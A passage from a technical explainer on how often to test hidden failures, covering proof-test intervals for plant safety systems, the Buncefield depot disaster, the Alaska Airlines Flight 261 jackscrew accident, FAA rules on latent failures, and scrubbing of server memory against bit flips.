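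The longer interval raises the total cost by only about 8%, because the cost curve is flat near its minimum. The effect on the safety claim is much larger. The planner would calculate an unavailability of 0.0003, well within SIL 3, but the actual figure is 0.0011, which is SIL 2.

### Staggered tests

Staff can also test the two devices half an interval apart, so that each still has a test every T hours. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), a guide from an industry group, works out the effect. Just after a test of one device, the other is already T/2 hours past its own. For the next T/2 hours, the probability that both are faulty is λt × λ(t + T/2), and then the devices swap roles and the pattern repeats. The average is

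U = (2/T) ∫₀^(T/2) λ²t(t + T/2) dt = λ²T²(1/12 + 1/8) = 5(λT)²/24

This is 37.5% less than (λT)²/3, with the same number of tests on each device. Each device is faulty as often as before, but when one is most likely to be faulty, the other has now been tested fairly recently. The peak joint probability also falls by half, from (λT)² to (λT)²/2.

Staggering helps even more against common-cause faults. One of the two devices is now tested every T/2 hours, so a fault affecting both is found after T/4 hours on average instead of T/2. The 61508 Association assumes that whoever finds one device faulty then checks the other for the same fault. In a pair, repairing the first device is enough to restore protection, and repairing the second restores the backup. For the quarterly tests in the table, staggering cuts the total from 0.00071 to about 0.00037, and four fifths of that reduction comes from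 finding common-cause faults sooner.

Despite this, the 61508 Association says it would be very unusual for a plant to test a system's sensors in rotation. One likely reason is that separate tests may need two visits, or even two shutdowns, instead of one.

Many plants use three sensors and shut down when any two detect a problem. If staff test all three together, independent faults make this arrangement unavailable for a fraction (λT)² of the time. This is three times the fraction for a pair in which either sensor can trigger a shutdown, because any of three pairs of faults can disable the three-sensor arrangement. Operators accept this because a single faulty sensor can no longer cause a needless shutdown, and because comparing three readings helps identify a faulty sensor. With quarterly tests and the same λ and β, the total unavailability is 0.00103 for the three sensors and 0.00071 for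 the pair. The totals differ by less than a factor of three because the common-cause term is the same for both.

### Faults that the test cannot find

All of these formulas assume that a test finds every fault. In practice a test may leave out the pipe that connects a sensor to the process, or show that a valve moves without showing that it seals. Let C be the coverage, the share of faults that the test can reveal, and let the rest stay hidden until a full overhaul, which happens every L hours. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, treat the device as two imaginary ones, with faults of one kind in each. The unavailability is then

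U ≈ CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

L is usually much longer than T, so even a small gap in coverage raises unavailability substantially. Green and Bell consider a component with a fault rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, yearly tests and ten years between overhauls. A perfect test would give an unavailability of 0.00044. With 90% coverage it is 0.00083, nearly twice as much, and with 50% coverage it is 0.0024. Valve Magazine's *Are your safety instrumented systems proof tests effective* puts typical coverage at 40% to 90%.

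The overhaul term does not depend on T, so it does not affect the best test interval. Only the faults that the test can find matter, which gives T = √(2c/(kCλ)). The interval for a test with 50% coverage should therefore be about 1.4 times as long as for a complete test. An anxious operator might instead repeat the weaker test more often, which would add cost for little benefit.

That conclusion depends on why the test misses faults. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that coverage can also mean the probability that a test reveals whatever fault is present. If each test has an independent chance C of finding any fault, a fault stays hidden for an average of T(1/C − 1/2). For C = 0.5 that is one and a half intervals, and testing ten times as often cuts the hidden time to a tenth.

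Even when the misses are random, a test can be so poor that replacing the device regularly costs less overall than relying on the test. Berrade, Scarf and Cavalcante, in *Some insights into the effect of maintenance quality for a protection system*, give an example in which each inspection misses nine faults out of ten and a preventive replacement costs five times as much as an inspection. The best policy is to replace the device at every inspection, about 20 times in one mean lifetime. Because the device does not age, these replacements would be wasteful if the test were perfect. They are worthwhile here because a replacement guarantees a working device, while a clean test result is only weak evidence of one.

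### Partial-stroke valve tests

The valve is often the hardest part to test. Most shutdown valves stand open in normal operation, and closing one completely may stop the plant, which is expensive and brings the risks of a shutdown and restart. A partial-stroke test moves the valve through only part of its travel, typically 10% to 20%, and then returns it. This shows whether the valve has stuck without disturbing the process much, but it cannot show whether the valve would close fully or leak once closed.

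HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives illustrative fault rates for such a valve:

| Fault | Rate per year | Does a partial stroke reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The solenoid fails to release the valve | 0.005 | Yes |
| The valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| The valve does not close fully, or leaks | 0.001 | No |
| Other, unknown faults | 0.006 | No |

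The plant shuts down for a full test every four years. Without partial strokes, the valve's unavailability is 0.016 × 4/2 = 0.032. A partial stroke every three months reduces it to

0.009 × 0.25/2 + 0.007 × 4/2 = 0.0011 + 0.0140 = 0.0151

This is less than half the original figure. Doing the partial stroke ten times as often, about every nine days, would lower it by only 7%, to 0.0141, and even hourly strokes would not bring it below 0.014. A full test every two years instead of four, with the partial strokes still quarterly, would help far more, lowering the figure to 0.0081. More frequent strokes would also add wear, which the calculation leaves out.

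According to Rausand and Lundteigen, plant operators use partial strokes either to gain safety while keeping the old interval between full tests, or to shut the plant down less often while keeping the old unavailability. With quarterly strokes, the valve in HSE's example could go almost nine years between full tests before its unavailability returned to 0.032.

An operator who takes the longer interval relies heavily on the coverage estimate. If the partial strokes reveal only half of the faults credited to them, the unavailability over those nine years is about 0.051, 60% higher than with no partial strokes and a full test every four years. An operator who adds partial strokes but keeps the four-year interval still gains some safety, even if the estimate is wrong by that much.

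Rausand and Lundteigen describe a way to estimate coverage one type of fault at a time. For each type, analysts multiply its share of all dangerous faults, taken from historical data, by the probability that the partial stroke would reveal a fault of that type, then add up the results. The probability depends on the valve, how the test equipment moves it and how far staff can trust the reported result. In HSE's example, the largest entry among the undetected faults is "other, unknown", which valve data cannot determine precisely.

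### The disabled switch at Buncefield

At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, a periodic test could leave a safety device unable to work. The official account is *Buncefield*, by HSE and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate major hazards in England as the Competent Authority. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold six million litres. A gauge displayed the petrol level in the control room, but it stuck at 3:05 the next morning. The displayed level stayed constant while the tank kept filling, and none of the gauge's three high-level alarms sounded because they all relied on the same reading.

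The tank had a high-level switch for this situation, set above the alarm levels and independent of the gauge. If the tank's floating lid rose far enough, it would lift a weight hanging from the switch, raising a magnet that operated an electrical contact. The system would then sound an alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. The switch did not work that night, and petrol spilled from the roof vents from 5:37. A cloud of vapour spread until it was about 360 metres across and exploded just after 6:01, by which time more than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. Over 40 people were injured, none fatally, and the fire burned for five days.

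The switch had a lever so that staff could test it without filling the tank. In normal service the lever was horizontal. To test the switch, a technician removed a padlock and raised the lever, which lifted the magnet and set off the alarm just as the floating lid would have done. The technician was then supposed to return the lever to horizontal and replace the padlock.

The lever could also go down. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, sold the same switch for detecting low levels, and in that use lowering the lever was the test. On a high-level switch, lowering the lever disabled the switch. Only the padlock kept the lever from dropping into that position.

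TAV did not make this clear to its customers. Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch in July 2004, apparently thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering and did not fit it. Nobody on the site knew that the padlock mattered, so after periodic tests staff left the lever either in the disabling position or free to fall into it.

A successful test of the contact and alarm with the lever raised was good evidence that the switch worked at that moment, but not that it would still work a minute later. More frequent tests would only have given staff more chances to leave the lever loose. As with the closed valves at Three Mile Island, checking the equipment's position after the test would have been more useful than another test, provided the person checking knew the right position. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal, so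 staff no longer have to remember to secure it.

The same contractor maintained the gauge and had installed the switch, and the site had no effective system for following up faults in either. The two devices could therefore fail from a common cause, although they worked on different principles. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, roughly once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it and letting it settle again, and sometimes called in the contractor, but nobody established the cause. Because the gauge failed so often, the switch was not the rarely needed last defence it should have been.

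Known faults could also go unrepaired for months. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, yet the tank stayed in use for about twelve weeks before anyone fitted a replacement. Another busy petrol tank had no working switch for at least nine months. The formula λT/2 leaves out repair time, which is reasonable if repairs take hours. With monthly testing, a fault stays hidden for about two weeks on average, so a twelve-week wait for repair outweighs any time that more frequent testing could save.

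Five companies were convicted, and HSE's *Buncefield response* puts their combined fines and costs at almost £10 million.

### What guidance now requires of a proof test

IEC 61511 defines a proof test as one performed to detect dangerous hidden faults so that a repair can restore the system to an "as new" condition, or as close to it as practical. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* points out that unavailability calculations typically assume that the tests reveal every dangerous hidden fault, but real tests sometimes miss some. Testing would destroy some parts, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, and others are inaccessible while the plant runs or dangerous for workers to test. Sometimes the test method is too weak, for example when a test of two redundant channels would pass with only one working.

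A single test seldom finds every fault, so plants combine several. Operations Engineer's *Testing of safety systems* lists partial valve strokes, full valve tests during shutdowns, overhauls to check that valves seal tightly, and tests on the running plant that exercise as much of the chain from sensor to valve as possible. Each test has its own interval and finds its own share of the faults, so each needs its own term in the calculation.

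Green and Bell say a written procedure should state how the equipment ought to respond, at what reading and how quickly, and what counts as a pass. Staff should simulate abnormal conditions at the sensor, watch what the valve does, and try every combination of sensors that ought to trigger a shutdown. A senior, competent person should carry out a new procedure on the real equipment before the plant adopts it. If a test instrument later proves inaccurate, staff must recheck everything they tested with it since its last successful calibration.

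The record should give the equipment's condition as the technician found it and as they left it. At Buncefield, an entry for the lever's final position would have helped only if the procedure had also required the lever to be horizontal and locked. The record should also show whether the system would have worked in a real emergency, because a technician who cleans and frees a valve before testing it may remove the evidence of a fault.

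These records let a plant check the fault rate it used to set its test interval. In Green and Bell's example, 750 similar devices have 14 dangerous failures in ten years, a rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. They advise using a statistical method that allows for chance when there are fewer than about ten failures. They also advise plants to be slow to replace an assumed rate with a lower one, since a short run without failures may be due to luck or to a test that cannot detect them.

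## Aircraft wear inspections and limits on hidden failures

A proof test checks whether an idle device has already failed. Many aircraft inspections instead look for parts that still work but have begun to wear or crack, so that mechanics can replace them before they fail. The interval between these inspections has to be short compared with the time a part takes to go from detectably worn to broken. Alaska Airlines lost an aircraft in 2000 after extending one of these intervals too far.

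### The loss of Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-83 flying from Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, to San Francisco, dived into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. In *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the crash to a worn nut in the tail.

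The horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, tilts to hold the aircraft's nose at the right angle. On the MD-80 family, which includes the MD-83, a motor tilts it with a jackscrew, a long screw that turns inside a bronze nut. The screw hardly wears, but the nut's threads do, and no other part can hold the stabiliser if they fail. On Flight 261 the threads had lost about 90% of their thickness. They sheared off in flight, the stabiliser jammed and later broke free, and the pilots could not recover from the final dive.

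Mechanics track this wear by measuring "end play", the distance the screw can move up and down inside the nut. On a new jackscrew it is at most 0.010 inch. The manufacturer, Douglas, expected it to grow by about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours and set a limit of 0.040 inch. The NTSB estimated that the threads start to slide over each other at about 0.093 inch.

The nut wears much faster without grease, and the NTSB found no effective lubrication on the threads. The passage that feeds grease to them was full of dry residue, according to *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The mechanic responsible for the last greasing, four months before the crash, thought the job took about an hour, but Boeing, which had by then taken over the manufacturer, estimated 4.5 person-hours.

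### How the intervals grew

Alaska Airlines had lengthened the intervals for both greasing the jackscrew and measuring its wear. The table gives them in flight hours.

| Year | Greasing | Wear check |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | 2,550 | 9,550 |

The 1996 figures are converted from limits the airline set in months. It increased the interval between wear checks from 26 months to 30, or 15%. But its aircraft were also flying more, so the interval in flight hours grew by about half. Every other US airline flying these aircraft had a limit in flight hours for the wear check.

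The NTSB could not establish what evidence, if any, the airline had offered for the longer greasing intervals of 1988, 1991 and 1994. In 1996 the airline cited the manufacturer's new recommendation of 3,600 hours. The manufacturer had earlier recommended 600 to 900 hours, and its first design documents, from 1964, gave 300 to 350. The people who set the new interval had not considered the 600-to-900-hour recommendation or consulted the design engineers.

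The wear check took place at every second "C check", a major periodic inspection that covers many tasks. To justify lengthening the interval between C checks in 1996, the airline reviewed the defects mechanics had recorded on five aircraft from a fleet of just over 40. It identified two tasks that needed shorter intervals, but nobody analysed the wear check separately, and its interval grew with the rest. The FAA approved the change.

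The accident aircraft had its last wear check in September 1997, after 17,699 flight hours. The first reading was 0.040 inch, exactly at the limit, and the mechanic and inspector planned to replace the nut. The inspector later asked how far a part at the limit was from exceeding it, "especially if you got another two years" until the next check. Three days after the first reading, another team measured the end play five more times, read 0.033 inch each time, and returned the aircraft to service.

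Both readings were within the limit, but even at the normal wear rate, the end play would have exceeded it over the next 9,550 hours, reaching about 0.043 inch from the lower reading and 0.050 from the higher one. A wear limit is therefore meaningful only together with the interval until the next check. That check was due in March 2000, but the aircraft crashed in January, nearly 9,000 flight hours after the previous one.

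The NTSB named insufficient lubrication as the reason for the excessive wear, and the extended greasing and wear-check intervals as contributing causes. Grease properly applied every 2,550 hours protected the rest of the fleet. But one missed greasing now left a jackscrew without fresh grease for 5,100 hours, compared with 1,000 under the 1987 schedule, and the longer wear-check interval gave mechanics fewer chances to notice the wear. Under the manufacturer's limit of 7,000 or 7,200 hours, a wear check would have been due at least 1,800 hours before the crash. Boeing's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission* also blamed poor lubrication and the extended wear-check interval together. The NTSB also faulted the design for having no fail-safe mechanism to protect the aircraft if the threads gave way.

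### The delay-time model

Maintenance researchers use the delay-time model for parts like this nut. The part runs for some time with no detectable defect. A defect then becomes detectable and, if nobody finds it, causes a failure after a time h, called the delay time. An inspection can prevent the failure only if it takes place during this time.

Suppose that h is fixed, that checks take place every T hours, and that a check always reveals a detectable defect. The defect is equally likely to appear at any point between two checks, so the wait for the next check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. The check comes in time if that wait is shorter than h, so the chance of catching the defect is

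min(1, h/T)

The mean time to failure does not appear in this formula. It affects how many defects arise, but not what share of them the checks catch. To see what this means for the best interval, let defects arise at a rate λ, let a check cost c, and let a failure cost M more than a planned replacement. If T is longer than h, the cost per hour is

C(T) = c/T + λM(1 − h/T)

When λMh is greater than c, this cost falls as T shrinks towards h. Making T shorter than h adds checks without preventing more failures, so the best interval is h. When λMh is less than c, checking costs more than it saves at any interval. The defect rate therefore determines whether to check but not how often, whereas under the square-root rule for hidden faults, the best interval changes gradually with the fault rate.

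Real checks miss some defects. If each check has an independent chance p of revealing a detectable defect, the chance of catching it is p·h/T when T is longer than h. For shorter intervals, let n be the whole number of intervals that fit into h, and f the remaining fraction of an interval. At least n checks fall within h, and one more does with probability f, so the chance of catching the defect is

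1 − (1 − p)ⁿ(1 − pf)

A defect in the jackscrew counts as detectable once the end play passes 0.040 inch, and the threads start to give way at 0.093 inch. The delay time is how long the nut takes to wear by the 0.053 inch in between. At the expected wear rate this is 53,000 hours, so an inspection interval of 9,550 hours looks very safe.

But a badly greased nut wears faster than expected. If the reading of 0.040 inch in 1997 was right, the nut on Flight 261 wore by at least 0.053 inch in about 9,000 hours, or roughly 0.006 inch per 1,000 hours. That gives an h of about 8,800 hours. Soon after the accident, mechanics found a jackscrew on a Hawaiian Airlines DC-9, an older relative of the MD-80, that had worn at about 0.015 inch per 1,000 hours because grit had got into the grease. Its h would be about 3,500 hours. The table gives the chance of catching each nut with a perfect check and with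 one that reveals 80% of defects, a figure assumed for illustration.

| Check interval | h = 8,800: perfect | h = 8,800: 80% | h = 3,500: perfect | h = 3,500: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (after the accident) | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 92% |
| 6,400 hours (Alaska, 1988) | 100% | 86% | 55% | 44% |
| 7,200 hours (manufacturer) | 100% | 84% | 49% | 39% |
| 9,550 hours (Alaska, 1996) | 92% | 74% | 37% | 29% |

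The 92% in the last row is an average over all the times a defect might appear. Flight 261 had the worst possible timing, because its nut reached the limit around the time of a check and then had a full interval to wear. With that timing, any interval longer than h allows a failure.

According to the NTSB, the usual practice for aircraft structures is to allow two complete inspection cycles before the predicted failure, and more if how the part will fail is uncertain. The inspection interval T is therefore at most h/2. If each inspection finds 80% of defects and the misses are independent, two inspections together miss 4% of them.

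The misses may not be independent. The five matching readings of 0.033 inch came from the same team using the same tool, so an error in the tool would have affected all five. The NTSB concluded that the airline had made this tool itself, and found that tools the airline made could give readings up to 0.005 inch too low. The airline maintained that the tool was a Douglas product. The NTSB could not tell whether the tool had given a wrong reading.

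The measurement was also unreliable in general. The NTSB compared readings made on aircraft with readings of the same jackscrews on a workbench, using 63 pairs after removing one outlier. The aircraft readings accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the more careful workbench readings. Errors could be as large as 0.030 inch in either direction, which is more than half the distance between the wear limit and the point where the threads give way.

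After the accident, the FAA ordered wear checks every 2,000 hours and greasing every 650 hours. The NTSB doubted that 2,000 hours was short enough. A nut just inside the limit that wore as fast as the Hawaiian one would reach about 0.069 inch by the next check and, if mechanics missed it then, 0.099 inch by the one after. The FAA replied that a nut worn beyond 0.080 inch could still carry its load, and that mechanics would also look for metal shavings at each greasing. This defence is reasonable because the search for shavings isn't subject to the measuring tool's errors. But the search still depends on the same mechanics doing the greasing properly, which had not happened on Flight 261.

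### Why a clean record is weak evidence

The NTSB objected that the airline and the FAA had apparently treated the jackscrew's lack of significant maintenance history as grounds for a longer interval. The sample of five aircraft was too small to justify one. After the accident, investigators found three jackscrews with excessive wear rates among the airline's 34 MD-80s. A random sample of five from such a fleet would miss all three 61% of the time. Larger samples reduce the uncertainty only slowly. After n independent checks with no finding, the defect rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so after 300 clean checks it could still be 1 in 100.

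Even a very large clean record would mostly show that defects are rare. The inspection interval depends on how quickly a defect leads to failure once it appears, which such a record would not show. To estimate this time, h, engineers need to see how defects develop. Successive end-play readings could have shown how fast the airline's nuts were wearing, but until July 2000 mechanics did not have to record readings that were within the limits.

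A wear record also depends on the conditions under which staff collected it. If mechanics greased the nuts every 500 hours and found little wear, the frequent greasing may be the reason, and the record is of little use for predicting wear with greasing every 2,550 hours. The airline extended both intervals in 1996, so its existing records covered neither new interval.

Extending an interval in steps can add to the false confidence. With a good check, the risk barely rises until T exceeds h, so one harmless extension can make the next seem equally safe. For a nut with an h of 8,800 hours, extending the interval from 5,000 to 6,400 hours lets no defect through, but extending it from 6,400 to 9,550 makes a failure between checks possible.

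The NTSB recommended that the FAA require technical data and analysis for each task before an airline changes that task's interval, with a margin for missed or badly done work. It also wanted airlines to keep every end-play reading permanently and calculate a wear rate for each aircraft. This would let engineers spot a fast-wearing nut while its reading was still within the limit.

### Certification rules for hidden failures

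Aircraft designers can also limit how long a failure stays hidden. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA amended section 25.1309, which governs the safety of systems on new designs of large aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had added similar requirements to its counterpart, CS 25.1309, in January 2020.

The US rule defines a significant latent failure as one that, together with one or more other specific failures or events, would have hazardous or catastrophic results. "Catastrophic" means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. "Hazardous" includes a large reduction in safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the flight crew. Designers must eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise minimize how long they stay hidden.

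No single failure may be catastrophic, and any catastrophic combination must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The new rule adds three conditions for a catastrophe that takes only two failures, if either could stay hidden for more than one flight:

- Adding further protection against faults must be impractical.
- Once one hidden failure is present, the chance of the catastrophe must still be "remote", or no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.
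- For each active failure that could complete the catastrophe, the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with it must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The third condition sets a maximum check interval. With a constant fault rate λ and perfect checks, the chance of a hidden failure peaks at about λT just before each check, so keeping it below 1 in 1,000 requires

T ≤ 0.001/λ

Suppose a backup valve can fail unnoticed at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, the main valve fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷, and losing both would destroy the aircraft. The limit of one in a billion alone would require 10⁻⁷ × λT/2 to be no more than 10⁻⁹, which allows an interval of 100,000 flight hours. Few airliners fly much longer than that, so the backup might never be checked. Near the end of that interval, about 2% of the aircraft would be flying with a failed backup, and a failure of the main valve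 would destroy them.

With the limit of 1 in 1,000, the longest interval is 0.001/(2 × 10⁻⁷) = 5,000 hours, or about 16 months at the rate Alaska Airlines flew its MD-80s. If a second hidden failure with the same rate could combine with the loss of the main valve, the combined probability of the two hidden failures would have to stay within the limit, and the interval would fall to 2,500 hours. The older limit of one in a billion still matters when the main valve is less reliable. If the main valve failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, that limit would require a check every 1,000 hours.

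When safety depends on such a check, the manufacturer can make it a certification maintenance requirement, a compulsory task listed among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations. An airline needs more than its local FAA office's approval to lengthen the interval of such a task. Alaska Airlines had only that approval when it lengthened the interval of the wear check. The FAA describes this part of the rule as a response to an NTSB recommendation on wear that followed the Flight 261 investigation. The limit of 1 in 1,000 would not have covered the jackscrew, because losing the nut's threads was catastrophic by itself.

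### Arguments over the rule

The FAA's main argument for the rule was that a hidden failure can leave an aircraft one more failure away from disaster, and that the existing rules allowed the agency to certify such a design. Those rules also did not require inspections for significant latent failures, although manufacturers commonly specified them. The older limit applied to the average risk, which can be very low even if a few aircraft fly for years without a working backup.

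The FAA first proposed in 2022 to apply the limit of 1 in 1,000 to every significant latent failure that designers could not practically eliminate, except where meeting the limit was impractical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would cover failures that are harmless unless three or four others also occur. Manufacturers might have to redesign conventional systems or negotiate exceptions for little gain in safety. The FAA agreed and required the limit only for catastrophes caused by two failures, as an advisory group had recommended in 2010. It also accepted Garmin's proposal to exempt a hidden failure from the general duty to eliminate or minimise it if the system would meet the limits for catastrophic and hazardous failures with that failure already present. The exemption is sensible because checking for the failure adds little if the design is safe enough without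 the check.

Regulators in Brazil, Canada and Europe, along with several manufacturers, objected to differences between the FAA's text and the European rule because they would force companies to analyse the same aircraft twice. The FAA brought most of its text into line. Some differences remain, including the exemption Garmin proposed, which the European rule does not have.

Boeing, Gulfstream, Garmin and two trade associations wanted compulsory maintenance checks only for failures with catastrophic or hazardous results. Canada's regulator wanted the rule to also cover "major" failures, which significantly reduce safety margins or increase the crew's workload. The FAA kept major failures in the rule but agreed to require checks only "as necessary".

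Garmin also questioned whether the FAA had justified the cost of applying the new limits to systems that had never had them. The FAA replied that the added cost was minimal, because manufacturers already had to meet the European requirements. That is a fair estimate of the cost the US rule adds, but it doesn't establish whether the limit of 1 in 1,000 is itself worth the cost of meeting it.

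## Scrubbing computer memory

Like the failed backup valve on an aircraft, a flipped bit in a server's memory does no harm by itself, but one more fault could cause the data around it to be lost. Main memory consists of DRAM chips, which store each bit as a tiny electric charge. A neutron from a cosmic ray, among other causes, can disturb the charge and turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. Servers guard against this with an error-correcting code, which consists of extra bits computed from the data and stored beside it.

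The most common code for main memory corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two, according to *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for coordinating the layers of error correction in modern memory. The code is called SEC-DED, for "single-error correction, double-error detection", and typically adds 8 check bits to each word of 64 data bits. Each check bit records whether a particular selection of the data bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. The memory controller, the circuit that handles reads and writes, recomputes the check bits whenever it reads the word.

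In a standard design, every bit affects an odd number of checks, and no two bits affect the same set. After one flip, an odd number of checks disagree with the stored values, and the set of disagreements identifies the bit to flip back. After two flips, an even number disagree. The controller can report that the word is wrong but cannot tell which bits to change, so the computer may have to stop a program or restart. Three flips can produce the same disagreements as a single flip somewhere else, in which case the controller flips a correct bit and passes on wrong data without warning.

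A single flipped bit is therefore a latent error that is harmless if the controller finds it in time. Scrubbing is meant to correct it before a second bit flips in the same word.

### Demand and patrol scrubbing

When a controller reads a faulty word, it can correct the copy it sends to the processor but leave the stored version wrong. DDR5 chips, the current generation of server memory, have a small error-correcting code of their own that does the same on ordinary reads. *Self-Managing DRAM* (2022) notes that the chip neither writes the corrected word back nor records the correction.

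In demand scrubbing, when a program reads a word with a correctable error, the controller also writes the corrected word back to memory. This adds almost no work, since the program needed the word anyway, but it leaves errors in words that programs seldom read.

In patrol scrubbing, the controller works through all of memory in the background, reading each word, correcting it if necessary and writing it back. It spreads each pass over a fixed interval, then starts again. Servers typically make one to a few passes a day, according to *RAMPART* (Woo, Elsasser and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the memory company Rambus.

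### The rate of double errors

Suppose a memory has N words, and bits flip at random at a rate of λ per word per hour, counting check bits. A patrol pass clears each word every T hours. If λT is small, the chance of two flips in the same word between passes is about (λT)²/2. There are N words and 1/T passes per hour, so uncorrectable errors arise at a rate of

N × (λT)²/2 × 1/T = Nλ²T/2

and the mean time to failure is 2/(Nλ²T). Halving the interval halves the number of failures, while doubling the flip rate quadruples it.

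The sawtooth calculation gives the same result. On average, a fraction λT/2 of the words contain a flipped bit, and each of those words receives another flip at rate λ.

Saleh, Serrano and Patel (1990), in *Reliability of scrubbing recovery-techniques for memory systems*, derived simple expressions for the mean time to failure with checks at fixed intervals and at random times. Random checks better describe demand scrubbing. If they come every T hours on average, a flip goes unchecked for an average of T hours, instead of T/2 with fixed intervals, so the mean time to failure is half as long.

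The formula also shows what patrol passes add to demand scrubbing. Suppose programs read half of the words every minute and the other half once a month. With demand scrubbing alone, a flip stays in memory for about a week on average, almost entirely because of the rarely read half. A daily patrol pass cuts that average to about six hours and reduces double errors by the same factor of 30.

If checking one word costs c and an uncorrectable error costs M, the total cost per hour is Nc/T + MNλ²T/2, and the best interval is

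T = (1/λ)√(2c/M)

N cancels out, so a larger memory does not need more frequent passes, although each pass takes more work. The interval halves when the fault rate λ doubles, whereas under the ordinary square-root rule λ would have to quadruple.

### A worked example

In *A Study of DRAM Failures in the Field*, Sridharan and Liberty (2012) found 14.2 transient single-bit faults per billion hours in each one-gigabit chip of Jaguar, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Transient faults disappear when the controller overwrites the bit. For a 72-bit word, the flip rate in the formula is therefore λ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per hour.

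Take a server with one tebibyte (TiB) of memory, which is about 137 billion words. A bit flips somewhere in it roughly once every 11 months. With a daily patrol pass, the mean time until one word has two flipped bits at once is 2/(Nλ²T) ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁷ hours, or about 76 trillion years.

Without scrubbing, the chance that no word has had two flips by time t is about e^(−Nλ²t²/2), which gives a mean time to failure of (1/λ)√(π/(2N)). The table compares the options for this server.

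| Protection | Mean time to the first uncorrectable error |
|---|---|
| No code | 1 year |
| SEC-DED, no scrubbing of any kind | 400,000 years |
| SEC-DED, one pass a year | 210 billion years |
| SEC-DED, random checks averaging one a day | 38 trillion years |
| SEC-DED, one pass a day | 76 trillion years |

The code provides nearly all the protection. At this flip rate, the risk of double errors from independent flips gives the owner of an ordinary server almost no reason to scrub, let alone daily.

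The result is very different where bits flip often. The Cassini spacecraft, launched in 1997, carried two data recorders with 2.5 gigabits of DRAM each, and in its first years of flight it reported about 280 single-bit errors a day. If each word held 64 data bits, two flips would first occur in the same word after an average of about 40 days without scrubbing, or about five and a half years with daily scrubbing.

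Processor caches, the small, fast memories beside the processor, have the advantage of containing few words. In *Cache Scrubbing in Microprocessors*, Mukherjee and colleagues (2004) calculated how often two particle strikes would hit the same cache word, and concluded that at the flip rates of the time, only caches of hundreds of megabytes or more needed scrubbing. This is consistent with the formula above, which predicts that a 32-megabyte cache whose contents never changed would last about 970 years without scrubbing if each bit flipped once in a trillion hours. Real caches replace their contents constantly, which removes many flips before a second can hit the same word.

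### Counting errors and counting faults

The 76 trillion years depend on the square of the flip rate, so the source of that rate matters a great deal. Schroeder and Pinheiro (2009), in *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, studied Google's servers over two and a half years and many millions of module-days. They found 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion hours per megabit, far more than earlier studies had, and more than 8% of memory modules had at least one error per year. If these figures were used as flip rates, the expected time between double errors in the one-TiB server would be 3 to 23 years, even with daily passes.

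The formula needs a rate of new, independent flips. The error figures can overstate that rate by orders of magnitude, because a single fault can produce many errors. A stuck bit produces another error each time the controller reads it, possibly for weeks. On Jaguar, about 930 faulty chips produced nearly 250,000 logged errors in an average month. Sridharan and Liberty therefore counted each faulty chip once.

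Fault rates vary too, though much less. AMD's *advanced memory device correction*, a white paper promoting a feature of its processors, puts the fault rate of a DDR4 chip at about 5.5 times that of a chip from the previous generation, DDR3. If the flip rate in the worked example were 5.5 times as high, double errors would be 30 times as frequent, but the mean time to failure would still be 2.5 trillion years.

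### Permanent and multi-bit faults

The derivation assumes that every fault flips one bit and that rewriting the bit repairs it. Sridharan and Liberty tested both assumptions on Jaguar's 18,688 nodes, which had about 2.69 million DRAM chips in total. Over 11 months, a chip in the machine developed a fault about every six hours.

Sridharan and Liberty used Jaguar's patrol scrubber to classify the faults. It rewrote every location once every few hours, which should have removed any transient error. If a chip produced errors in only one scrub interval, they counted the fault as transient. If errors appeared in later intervals too, they counted it as permanent, even if it came and went. About 29% of the faulty chips had errors in only one interval, so at least 70% of the faults were permanent. Half of all faults affected more than one bit, often a whole row, column or bank of the chip, probably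 because shared circuitry had failed.

Newer chips have a larger share of single-bit faults than older ones. Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024), mainly from AMD and Google, corrected their earlier study of DDR4 memory from two vendors after finding a bug that had misclassified some single-bit faults as two-bit faults. In the corrected data, about 77% of faults affected one bit and the rest affected several. Only 39% of the faults in one vendor's chips and 28% in the other's were probably transient.

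A single fault that corrupts two bits of the same word immediately causes an error that SEC-DED cannot correct. Beigi and colleagues estimate that faults capable of causing uncorrectable errors arise at a rate of 17 per billion chip-hours in one vendor's chips and 23 in the other's. At those rates, a one-TiB server with 576 chips would have one such fault every 9 to 12 years, and a fleet of 10,000 of these servers would have two or three a day.

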